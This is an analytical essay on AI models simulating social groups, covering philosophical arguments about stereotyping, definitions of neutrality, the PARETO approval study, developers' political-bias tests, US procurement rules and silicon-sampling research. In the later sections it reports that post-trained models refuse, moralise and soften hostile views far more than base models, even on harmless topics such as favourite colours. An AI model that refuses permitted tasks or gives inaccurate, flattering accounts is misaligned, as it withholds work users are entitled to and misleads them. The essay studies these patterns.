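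In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (2026), Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction when models rated groups instead of speaking as their members. They compared 193 human raters with five open models on stereotypes about 50 groups. The models rated marginalised groups, such as Black, gay and transgender women, more negatively than the human raters did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively.

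The represented group here is the raters, and the affected group is the people they rated. The models made the raters look more prejudiced than they were and demeaned the people being rated, so a more accurate model would have been better for both groups. The gap between models and raters was 1.5 to 2 times the variation in the raters' own answers across traits. Every model also matched the raters noticeably less closely for some groups than for others.

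### Can a correct statistic wrong somebody?

More accurate models would fix these errors, but the philosopher Rima Basu argues that accuracy isn't enough when a belief concerns a particular person. *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* (2019) describes a conference dinner where most of the philosophers are white and many of the waiters are not. A guest named Jim takes a guest with darker skin for a waiter and asks for more water. The odds favoured his guess. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, a waiter called Spencer cites studies showing that black diners tip less on average, and concludes that a black diner at his table will tip badly.

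Taken together, the two papers suggest this argument:

1. People can wrong one another through what they believe, as well as through what they say and do.
2. People owe it to one another to relate to each other as persons, who have their own understanding of who they are, and not as objects whose behaviour they predict.
3. Somebody who decides what an individual is like from facts about the individual's group treats that individual as an object to predict.
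4. Correct facts don't change this, because the wrong lies in how the believer relates to the person.
5. Such a belief can therefore wrong the person even when it is true and the evidence supports it.

The first premise is the most disputed. Basu defends it with the case of a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. Sanjeev happens to have just cooked curry, and he will never learn what the hermit thinks. Basu holds that the hermit wrongs him anyway, just as an unfaithful partner does even if the affair is never discovered. She gives readers who don't share this intuition little other reason to accept the premise, and she describes her aim as making the idea plausible.

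She also limits the second premise. Friends often show care by predicting what someone needs, and people sometimes invite or permit such predictions. The duty is stronger towards members of marginalised groups, whose self-respect depends more on how others see them.

One objection is that people can't have duties about what to believe, because they can't choose their beliefs. Basu replies that people influence their beliefs through the evidence they look for and how they weigh it, and that some philosophers deny that duties require control.

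Osborne, in *What do we epistemically owe to each other?*, agrees that something has gone wrong in Basu's cases but explains it differently, arguing that the believer has often ignored evidence. In one case, Maria smells wine on her partner Mark, who has been sober for eight months, and concludes that he has started drinking again. She has overlooked those eight months, which are strong evidence that Mark values staying sober. Osborne also borrows the philosopher Georgi Gardiner's reply that real prejudiced beliefs nearly always involve bad reasoning, though he grants that it is an open question whether they always do.

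Osborne thinks that when the evidence supports the belief, morality governs a person's regard for others, meaning how they see and value them, and not the belief itself. Jim can believe that a guest is very likely a waiter and still respect the guest fully. He may owe it to the guest to look for more evidence, weigh it carefully and avoid acting on a guess.

Osborne's position seems more convincing about private belief, because it doesn't require anybody to believe against the evidence. The disagreement matters less for AI output. A chatbot that tells a user what a Latter-day Saint colleague thinks about same-sex marriage is no longer just forming a belief, but attributing to a real person a view they haven't expressed. Both philosophers would have grounds to object, and the remedy is to ask the colleague.

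Taken literally, the argument doesn't apply to a simulated respondent. The pollster's 41st believer doesn't exist, so has no self-understanding to ignore. The statement that 37% of white evangelicals support same-sex marriage doesn't attribute a view to any individual either. The argument does apply when a persona stands in for a real person. If a company simulates a named employee from her age and religion, then consults the simulation instead of her, it treats her as something to predict. Her consent would matter, since Basu allows predictions that people invite.

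It also applies to readers who draw conclusions about real people from a simulation. A manager who reads the pollster's results and assumes that a Latter-day Saint on the team opposes same-sex marriage will be wrong almost half the time. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson cite a related worry that once predicting people's decisions takes little effort, letting them decide for themselves will start to seem like too much work. That worry would remain even if models became perfectly accurate.

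### Whose version of the group's view?

Even when everyone agrees on who belongs to a community, its members may disagree about what it stands for, and some have more power than others to speak for it. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Okin (1997) described a conflict between feminists, who want equality for women, and multiculturalists, who want to preserve disadvantaged cultures. According to a summary in Times Higher Education, she argued that granting group rights to a minority culture strengthens its elite and keeps women subordinate.

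Political theorists now call people in this position "internal minorities", a term Green (1994) used in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* includes women, children, LGBTQ+ people and members of lower castes among them. Women are usually about half of a community, so an internal minority can have less power than the rest of the community without being smaller in number.

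Okin's essay describes a French dispute of the late 1980s over whether Maghrebi girls could wear headscarves at school. Defenders of secular education sided with some feminists and with far-right nationalists. Much of the traditional left asked for flexibility and accused the other side of racism or cultural imperialism. A model trained on this argument would learn a lot about the views of French politicians and intellectuals, but perhaps very little about the girls' own views.

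Some of Okin's worry is therefore about accuracy. In a hypothetical religious community, half the members are women, and 50% of the women but only 24% of the men support same-sex marriage, so overall support is 37%. If men write nearly all the community's sermons and public statements, a model trained on them may estimate support at 24% or less. Even if it reproduces those texts exactly, it will misstate the community's opinion because the texts largely leave women out.

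A developer might try to protect dissenters by always presenting both sides equally. The next table compares that policy with copying the dominant view, using PRRI's figures on support for same-sex marriage.

| Community | Measured support | Copy of the dominant view | Equal balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latter-day Saints | 47% | 0% | 50% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 37% | 0% | 50% |
| Jehovah's Witnesses | 19% | 0% | 50% |

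Portraying members as evenly divided is almost accurate for Latter-day Saints but shows more than twice the actual dissent among Jehovah's Witnesses. Presenting only the majority view distorts Jehovah's Witnesses the least of the three communities, but still leaves out about one member in five. Saying only that "members disagree" would be true of all three communities but would hide the large differences between them.

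Small panels need extra care because random sampling can leave out a minority view. If a journalist asks for five simulated Jehovah's Witnesses and the model draws them at random in the right proportions, there is a 35% chance (0.81⁵) that none will support same-sex marriage. Deliberately including one supporter gives 20%, close to the measured 19%. For white evangelicals, two supporters out of five would be about right.

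Proportions still don't show which members a view burdens most. Gay members may be a few people in every hundred, so a panel of five will usually leave them out, although the community's teaching on marriage affects them more than anybody. A pollster can add their views without distorting the overall picture by presenting them separately, as the views of the members most affected. Real interviews would be much safer than simulation, because a model asked to speak as a gay Jehovah's Witness may rely mainly on what outsiders have written and express a secular campaigner's views in religious language.

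Critics have made a similar complaint about Okin. The Times Higher Education review describes her as advocating "Anglo" conformity. Replies to her continue to appear, such as *Why multiculturalism is good for women* (2025). In a talk with the same title as her work, Okin called looking for an easy answer to the question it asks "a hopeless quest".

The pollster's task is easier once the client says whose view they want. If the client wants to know what a church teaches, the official statement is the right source, even though 37% of members disagree with it. If the client wants to know what members think, the pollster needs survey figures, with separate figures for women and for younger members where the sample is large enough.

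## What neutrality between groups can mean

Many clients never say whose view they want, and developers who have to serve them all often promise neutrality. Neutrality means not favouring one contested view over another, but a developer can intend to be neutral and still treat the sides differently or produce results that favour one of them.

Suppose a user asks a model to describe what community A thinks of community B. Good surveys find that 60% of A consider B's members dishonest, and that 20% of B think the same of A.

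### Aim, effect and treatment

The political philosopher John Rawls described neutrality of aim as a standard for governments. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Fisher, Appel and colleagues, quotes his statement that a state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion. A developer meets this standard if nobody there sets out to help or harm A or B. The developer still meets it if a filter accidentally removes most of what A's members wrote about B and the model reports 30% instead of 60% as a result.

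Neutrality of effect concerns what happens to each side. Joseph Raz, another political philosopher, tied neutrality to helping or hindering the parties equally. An exact report will probably lower readers' opinion of A and may lead some to distrust B. If readers' trust in A falls by 8 points and in B by 3, the developer could equalise the effects only by changing the report. The easiest change is to soften A's views, which makes the report false.

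Rawls thought no state could achieve equal effects. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, gives a reason not to want them from a model. He imagines developers training a model until conversations with it no longer change anybody's vote. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so this model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie. In the same way, readers who learn that most of A distrusts B have good reason to revise their opinion of A.

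The political theorist Alan Patten defends neutrality of treatment, under which a state is neutral if its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally, regardless of what officials intended or how each way of life fares as a result. For a model, this would mean describing community A's view of community B with the same kinds of sources, the same detail and the same standard for repeating harsh remarks as it uses for B's view of A. Anyone can check this by swapping the names in the request, though the answers may differ even under equal treatment because the communities themselves differ.

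| What the model reports for A and B | Aim | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 20%, using the same method for both | Neutral | Unequal, because A looks worse | Neutral |
| 20% and 20%, because the developer wants to protect A's reputation | Not neutral | More equal | Not neutral |
| 30% and 20%, because a filter happened to remove A's harsher writing | Neutral | More equal | Not neutral |
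| 20% and 4%, because training made all harsh opinions less likely | Neutral | A gains more from the softening | Neutral |

Neutrality of treatment seems to suit descriptions best, since it is the only one of these standards that guides how a developer writes the answer without requiring a false one. But an answer can meet it and still be false. The last row, taken from the earlier example of preference training, counts as neutral in both aim and treatment even though both figures are far too low.

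### From a state to a company's model

Philosophers developed these standards for governments, which can force people to obey and which most people can't easily leave. Those facts give a state a strong reason not to take sides between its citizens' ways of life, but they mostly don't apply to a company. A user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. A church can commission a chatbot that argues for its teaching, and people who don't use it have little reason to object. The First Amendment, which stops the American government from restricting speech because of the views expressed, protects a company that wants to sell a partisan model.

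Fisher and colleagues give two other arguments that don't depend on force: people can reasonably disagree about which view is best, and neutrality respects people's ability to decide for themselves. Both apply to a company, and they matter more when it has hundreds of millions of users. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, even though nobody had told the models to persuade anyone.

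Describing a view is also different from promoting it. A state can be neutral on religion by having no official church, but a model that stays out of the question about A and B leaves the user without an answer. Accurately reporting that 60% of A distrust B isn't recommending distrust, even if it spreads some. Much of the philosophy of neutrality therefore applies better to a model's advice on how to vote than to its account of what a community thinks.

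### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that a fully neutral model is impossible in theory and, at present, in practice. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Neutrality rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility, so anyone who adopts it has already taken a position.
2. The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
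3. Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
4. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the actor's real intentions are hidden.
5. Models learn from biased data and biased evaluators, and their output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to. A referee can value fair play without taking a side in the match. Fisher and colleagues partly agree, since they allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept values such as tolerance. The premise matters more when a community rejects tolerance, because a model with tolerance built in then conflicts with part of what it has to describe.

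The point about moderate views applies only when a model gives its own opinion. A statement that 37% of white evangelicals support same-sex marriage describes the group's views, so the figure isn't a compromise between 0% and 100%. A developer still has to choose the wording and what else to mention, and those choices can favour someone.

The claim about inaction is too general. Refusing to describe A's hostility helps the stronger side if A is large and powerful, but it helps the weaker side if A is a small sect and B is most of the country.

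The fourth premise conflates being neutral with proving it. Intentions are also sometimes documented, as Google's were when it explained why Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers. And the premise covers only aim and effect, leaving out treatment, which a tester can check by swapping the names of two groups without knowing the developer's motives or what readers later did.

The technical premise is the best supported, but it describes a shortfall that developers can reduce. Randomness is the easiest part to reduce, because a simulated panel of several hundred will rarely miss a minority view that a panel of five could miss.

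Together, the premises make a good case that no answer will be neutral in every sense and to everyone's satisfaction. They don't show that all answers are equally partial, and Fisher and colleagues don't think they are. Fisher and colleagues cite Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Six of these would each have a model respond differently when a user asks what A thinks of B.

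| Approximation | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer |
| Avoidance | Offers related facts, such as where A and B live |
| Reasonable pluralism | Sets out every reasonable opinion within A |
| Output transparency | Answers, and labels any slant in the answer |
| Uniform neutrality | Gives the same answer whoever asks |
| Reflective neutrality | Adjusts the answer to the user's own leanings |

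The remaining two work on a larger scale. Developers can document a system's slant, or the market can offer many models with different slants.

Refusal disadvantages B, whose members may need to know how many of their neighbours distrust them. Avoidance is the closest to softening. In Fisher and colleagues' example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model gives the safe, true but almost useless reply that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18.

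Reasonable pluralism, which resembles the Overton pluralism that some alignment researchers propose, would show some of the variety within A. But Rawls left "reasonable" vague on purpose, and a developer who judges that distrust of B is unreasonable would leave out a view that 60% of A hold. Reflective neutrality may suit advice, but it makes little sense for descriptions, because a member of A would get a more favorable description of A than a member of B would, although A's opinions are the same in both conversations.

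Developers can also apply an approximation of neutrality where it doesn't belong. Fisher and colleagues asked models about rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought the models should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of views 68.8% of the time. That model is now old, and GPT-4o labeled the responses. In a small check, human labels matched GPT-4o's 75% of the time.

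### Maximum equal approval

Stray, a scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, asks whether people on each side of a dispute would accept an answer, rather than whether the answer is neutral in itself. A developer surveys both sides and finds the answers that each side approves of at the same rate, then chooses the one with the highest rate. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

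Suppose a model could give three answers to a disputed question. The first would win approval from 70% of one side and 20% of the other, the second from 40% of each, and the third from 30% of each. Maximum equal approval selects the second, because approval of the first is unequal and approval of the third is lower. But if the sides are the same size, more people overall would approve of the first answer (45%) than the second (40%).

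People approve of an answer, in Stray's sense, if they think it fairly represents their view alongside others, even if they wouldn't have written it themselves. He took the idea from Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Under that policy, editors should write so that the major participants in a dispute could all agree that the text presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they disagree with one another. Stray bases his case for equal approval on the equal dignity of the people in a dispute, so it doesn't require anyone to think that their opinions are equally good.

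Wikipedia's editors have to exclude some positions as fringe, and Stray's method needs a similar cut-off. He would include positions that many people hold, or that are "consequential to many people". He says a model asked about the shape of the earth normally needn't argue that it is flat, but that if the user believes in a flat earth, the model should perhaps present the best case for that view, in the hope that the case for a round earth will be more convincing.

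### What PARETO found

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on a large scale and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. They define neutrality using the approval scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, that two sides give an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one side's score without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier that minimises a measure of imbalance, such as |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

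Researchers could choose a different measure of imbalance, such as the ratio of the scores, or make the lower score as high as possible. If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer that it likes better than the other side does, all of these methods select the single point where the scores are equal. They can select different answers when researchers test only a few. If one answer scores 80 and 45 and another scores 44 and 60, minimising the difference selects the second, while maximising the lower score selects the first. In the study, the choice of method had little effect.

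The team picked 20 American disputes over values, such as abortion, gun control and mass deportation, and wrote one survey question for each to sort people into two sides. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to angry in either direction. They collected eight answers to every question. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

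The 7,434 participants each read four answers, on four different issues, without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, for a total of 208,152 evaluations. The main results use one of these statements, "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. A score of 0.68 is therefore a little below plain agreement (0.75), and doesn't mean that 68% approved.

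| Answer | Score from the conservative side | Score from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. Grok's default answer was almost as evenly approved but less popular with both sides, like the 30% and 30% answer in the example. It was on the frontier for only 5% of the issues.

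On average, people's approval was less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one written for their own side, but some losses were larger. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Since every balanced answer had one paragraph for each side, Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". When participants judged whether an answer was fair instead of whether they approved of it, the average loss was 2% or less, so the size of the loss depends on how the question is worded.

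All the participants were Americans on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and the issues were policy disputes with a large part of the public on each side. Each text had only about 19 readers, so the results are better evidence about kinds of answer than about any single answer.

A larger problem for portraying groups is that the balanced format suits a different kind of question. Giving each side a paragraph of equal length is sensible when someone asks whether same-sex marriage should be legal, but it would greatly overstate the dissent among Jehovah's Witnesses if someone asked what they think about it.

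### When the affected group has no side

On mass deportation, one of PARETO's issues, the two sides were supporters and opponents. The immigrants who might be deported were not a separate side. Some may have taken part, but a small group hardly changes an average. If 2% of a side drop from agreement to strong disagreement, that side's score falls by only 0.015.

Stray and colleagues discuss a related objection, that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that the less powerful side is often the smaller one, and equal approval gives it as much weight as the larger one. They add that openly favouring one side would drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has more power. They also accept that one side's approval may sometimes need to count for more.

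The first reply helps only groups that already count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing the sides by a rule that, when a population is divided among *k* positions, gives one to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. Stray thinks a survey can handle perhaps three to five groups. With five, the rule guarantees a position only to groups of 20% or more, which leaves out transgender people on the question of transgender athletes, another of PARETO's issues. His other criterion, that a position is consequential to many people, would help them more, but he doesn't say how to measure it.

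A developer could add the affected group as a third side. Suppose 60% of each main side and 10% of the affected group approve of one answer, while 50% of each main side and 45% of the affected group approve of another. A developer who surveyed only the main sides would choose the first answer, but including the affected group would change the choice to the second. Including the group seems a clear improvement when the question is what a country should do.

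Maximum equal approval works less well when the question is what group A thinks of group B. Members of both groups may dislike an accurate account of A's prejudice. If 50% of A and 40% of B approve of an accurate account, but 60% of each group approve of a softened one, maximum equal approval selects the softened one. Stray and colleagues expect misleading answers to lose approval because the side they hurt will object, but that safeguard fails when both sides prefer the same falsehood. Asking A's members whether the account states their view accurately would help, though some would still choose the flattering version.

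### How developers test for political bias

Developers mostly use other models as judges, which is much cheaper than surveying thousands of people. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair take opposite sides, for example by asking for an essay in favour of each party's healthcare policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges three things:

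- Even-handedness is whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.
- Opposing perspectives is how often an answer acknowledges the other side.
- Refusals is how often the model declines.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and refused 5% of requests. Newer models have replaced most of these, and Anthropic warns that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

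PARETO suggests that the warning is right. Liberals still approved of Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, more than conservatives did. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, because the models and questions differ, and because a model can treat two requests alike and still give answers that one side likes better. Anthropic measures how a model treats requests, while PARETO measures something closer to the effect on the audience.

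OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a liberal's angry question to a conservative's angry question. A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the tested model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. One-sided coverage doesn't count as a fault if the user asked for one side.

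In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models. The highest average among the earlier models was 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and strongly liberal ones produced the most. OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. That figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics.

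### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), memo M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, tells agencies how to apply it.

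The first of the order's two principles, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The word "intentionally" makes this largely a rule about developers' aims. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, quotes the order's example of an ideological dogma, DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Efforts to increase DEI at work are one of PARETO's 20 disputed issues, so people who favour them may doubt that the order's own aim is neutral.

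Under the exception, a model that reports A's judgments exactly seems to comply when a user asks what A thinks of B, because the user has requested those judgments. A developer who deliberately softens them without telling anyone probably doesn't comply, because the user didn't ask for the developer's judgment and can't easily find it. The phrase "readily accessible" suggests that the same softening might be acceptable if the developer disclosed it. The ban doesn't cover unintended softening, but a model that misstates how many of A's members distrust B still violates truth-seeking.

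OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and their contracts now differ considerably. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that default answers neither promote nor disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". This is stricter than the order because a contractor can break the rule unintentionally. The department can withhold payment from a contractor who doesn't fix a violation.

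The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took the opposite approach. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency's October 2026 clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and removes the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government keeps the right to test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Harper reports that later that month the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance with the order and the OMB memo is mandatory and gave them template contract language. The memo will lapse in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

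### Would any of these tests detect a softened portrayal?

Suppose a model reports that 20% of community A distrust community B and 4% of B distrust A, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. A paired test would probably miss these errors because both answers can be equally long, polite and well organised, though it would catch a model that described A's views fully and refused to describe B's. A model that reported 20% for both might look even better, while one that reported the true figures might seem harsher on A. Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives also gives credit for acknowledging the other side, which a softened portrayal is likely to do more often.

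Models used to grade even-handedness may have the same bias toward mild descriptions as the models they grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 92% of Anthropic's even-handedness judgments, while human graders agreed on only 85% in a similar test. But both are post-trained models, which Lyman and colleagues found give milder descriptions of political opponents than real people do. If both graders favor mild descriptions, their agreement is not evidence that those descriptions are accurate.

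OpenAI's test would catch some softening, such as when an answer dismisses the user's view or leaves out one side without good reason. But its questions cover politics and culture in general, and its graders don't compare a model's account of a community with what members of that community say. In PARETO, real people say whether they approve of an answer, but they may prefer the softened one.

The truth-seeking principle is more promising, because the share of A that distrusts B is a matter of fact. However, the OMB memo's example of a bias test again compares paired prompts. An agency that wanted to detect softening could ask the model what share of white evangelicals support same-sex marriage and compare the answer with PRRI's 37%. It would also need to have the model answer as several hundred white evangelicals and count how many support it, because a model can give the right figure and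 still portray too many of them as supporters.

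## Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can simulate a survey with a model in two main ways. In what Grief-Albert and colleagues call estimation, the model predicts the percentages directly. In what they call emulation, it answers as several hundred individuals, one after another, and a researcher counts the answers. Post-training affects the two methods quite differently, which matters to a pollster who wants an accurate figure without generating hundreds of hostile texts.

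### From a profile to a percentage

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, ran a typical emulation, which researchers also call silicon sampling:

1. They took 5,441 real respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, and worked out how common each answer was for eight characteristics: race, age, gender, ideology, party, church attendance, interest in politics and how often people discuss it.
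2. They drew 5,441 invented people at random from those frequencies and described each one in short sentences. One profile was of a black man of 43, slightly liberal and an independent, who does not attend church.
3. They gave a model one profile, one survey question and a numbered list of answers, and told it to reply with a single number. Every question started a fresh session.
4. They counted the replies and compared the percentages with those of the real respondents.

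If a pollster does the same for 300 white evangelicals and 180 of them support same-sex marriage, the result is 60%, 23 points above PRRI's figure.

Some researchers let the model reply in its own words and then sort each reply into one of the survey's answers, which adds another source of error. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a second model for the sorting, and it agreed with a human sorter on 74% of 200 replies.

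### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave this field its standard of success, algorithmic fidelity, in *Out of One, Many*, and set four criteria for it. Algorithmic fidelity is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model match those in human groups.

| Criterion | What it requires | A simulation of evangelicals that fails |
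|---|---|---|
| Social science Turing test | Readers can't tell the answers from human ones | A respondent adds that, as an AI, it has no religion |
| Backward continuity | Answers fit the profile, so a reader could infer much of the profile from them | A respondent says she has never believed in God |
| Forward continuity | Answers follow naturally from the question in form, tone and content | A respondent meets a yes-or-no question with an essay on the history of marriage |
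| Pattern correspondence | Across many answers, attitudes and characteristics go together as they do among real people | Age makes no difference to the answers, although it does among real members |

Argyle and colleagues asked for repeated evidence on all four criteria, from several data sources and many groups, but did not set a passing threshold. A model does not do better on any of the criteria by being nicer than the people it simulates. If a profile describes someone who dislikes a group, the model's answers must show that dislike to meet the backward continuity criterion.

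The results were encouraging, and hundreds of projects followed. But the model was an early version of GPT-3 with little post-training, so it was closer to a base model than to one a pollster would normally buy today.

### What post-training does to a simulated respondent

Lyman and colleagues based their test of liking and disliking on these criteria. The test produced 5,400 completions, and GPT-4o answered yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it contained an opinion. GPT-4o agreed with three human coders about as well as they agreed with one another on a check of 450 texts.

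| What the completion does | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2% | Up to ten times as often, depending on the prompt |
| Moralises | About 1% | About 40% |
| Comments as an AI assistant | Under 1% | About two-thirds, or nearly a quarter with an instruction not to |
| Gives an opinion | Over 13 points more often than post-trained models | Over 70% |
| Gives an opinion that fits the stated attitude | Nearly 80% | Nearly 20 points lower |
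| Says something negative about the group | About a third | About 9% |

The moralising figures come from identical prompts, but for the last three rows Lyman and colleagues also told the post-trained models not to editorialise. Refusals became more common with this instruction, so a pollster who uses it may get missing answers instead of moralising.

The gaps between the base and post-trained models were widest when the speaker had declared a dislike of the other group. The models behaved much more similarly when the speaker liked the group, and the post-trained models were slightly more likely to give a fitting opinion when the speaker neither liked nor disliked it. A simulation with this problem would mainly lose its hostile respondents, as in the earlier example of refusal training.

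Some of the caution had little to do with protecting anybody. Favourite colours are not a known basis for persecution, yet statements about them produced some of the largest gaps in whether a model gave an opinion at all, while statements about political parties produced almost none. When Lyman and colleagues reran all the prompts with a question about cargo shorts instead of a group, the gaps shrank, and the post-trained models became slightly more willing than the base models to give an opinion. Post-training therefore seems to have made these models reluctant to judge people, rather than to give opinions in general.

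Developers sometimes want this caution to apply to facts too. Lyman and colleagues quote a benchmark for toxic output whose creators say that a correct statement about Black unemployment can be highly controversial, and that models should be cautious when they mention data about disadvantaged groups. A model trained on that advice would have trouble reporting an unwelcome survey result.

### The comparison with 1,322 people

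The completions don't show what real people would have said, so Lyman and colleagues ran a second experiment, which asked the models for four words about each party. They gave every model the ideology, party, social status, age and gender of each of the 1,322 Americans who had done the same task in an earlier survey. They dropped one pair of small models that could hardly do the task.

The human respondents used more negative and more extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. The base models reproduced this gap, but it was much smaller in the post-trained models. Someone who checks models for political slant would probably welcome the more even treatment of the parties, but the output reflects how Americans talk about them less accurately.

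However, the base models' lists were too negative overall, and post-training overcorrected, making the lists too positive. A pollster who switched to a base model to avoid softening would risk making people sound more hostile than they are.

Post-training also brought improvements. Most post-trained models stopped after four words, while most base models kept writing, sometimes repeating invented facts about the speaker until they ran out of room. The post-trained models referred less to social groups, which brought them closer to the human respondents. Their lists also made the supposed writer's party easier to guess, and in all but one pair of models the rate of correct guesses moved closer to the rate for human lists. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is always better, and advise researchers to test both on their intended task. The models they studied date from 2024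 or earlier, and GPT-4o, itself a post-trained model, judged the tone of every list.

### Measuring the distance from a real survey

To compare a whole set of percentages with a real survey, Grief-Albert and colleagues use total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × Σ |*H*(*i*) − *M*(*i*)|

Here *H*(*i*) is the share of human respondents who choose answer *i*, and *M*(*i*) is the share of simulated respondents who do. The result runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two groups have no answers in common. It equals the share of simulated respondents who would have to change their answers to match the survey.

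Suppose a community answers a question about same-sex marriage as shown in the top row of this table, and two simulations each get 20 of every 100 respondents wrong.

| | Strongly favour | Favour | Oppose | Strongly oppose | TVD | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real community | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | | |
| Toned-down simulation | 10% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Converted simulation | 30% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.60 |

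For the toned-down simulation, the differences are 0, 0, 20 and 20 points, and half their sum is 20 points, or 0.20. The converted simulation gets the same score, although it moves strong opponents to strong support. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps each misplaced respondent has moved along the scale, so it gives the converted simulation a higher score. A researcher who wants to know whether a simulation has softened a view or reversed it needs both measures and should also look at the percentages.

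### Emulation or estimation?

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economics questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. The models simulated Americans in general and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes. For emulation, each model produced 100 free-text answers to every question. For estimation, it received the possible answers and gave a percentage for each. The table shows the average TVD, so lower is better.

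| Model | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Every base model emulated better than its post-trained version, but none did it well. On emulation, the base models beat a policy of giving every answer an equal share in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21, so their mistakes tended to be close to the right answer. The post-trained models were far worse than equal shares at emulation. Measured by repeated two-word phrases, their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers were.

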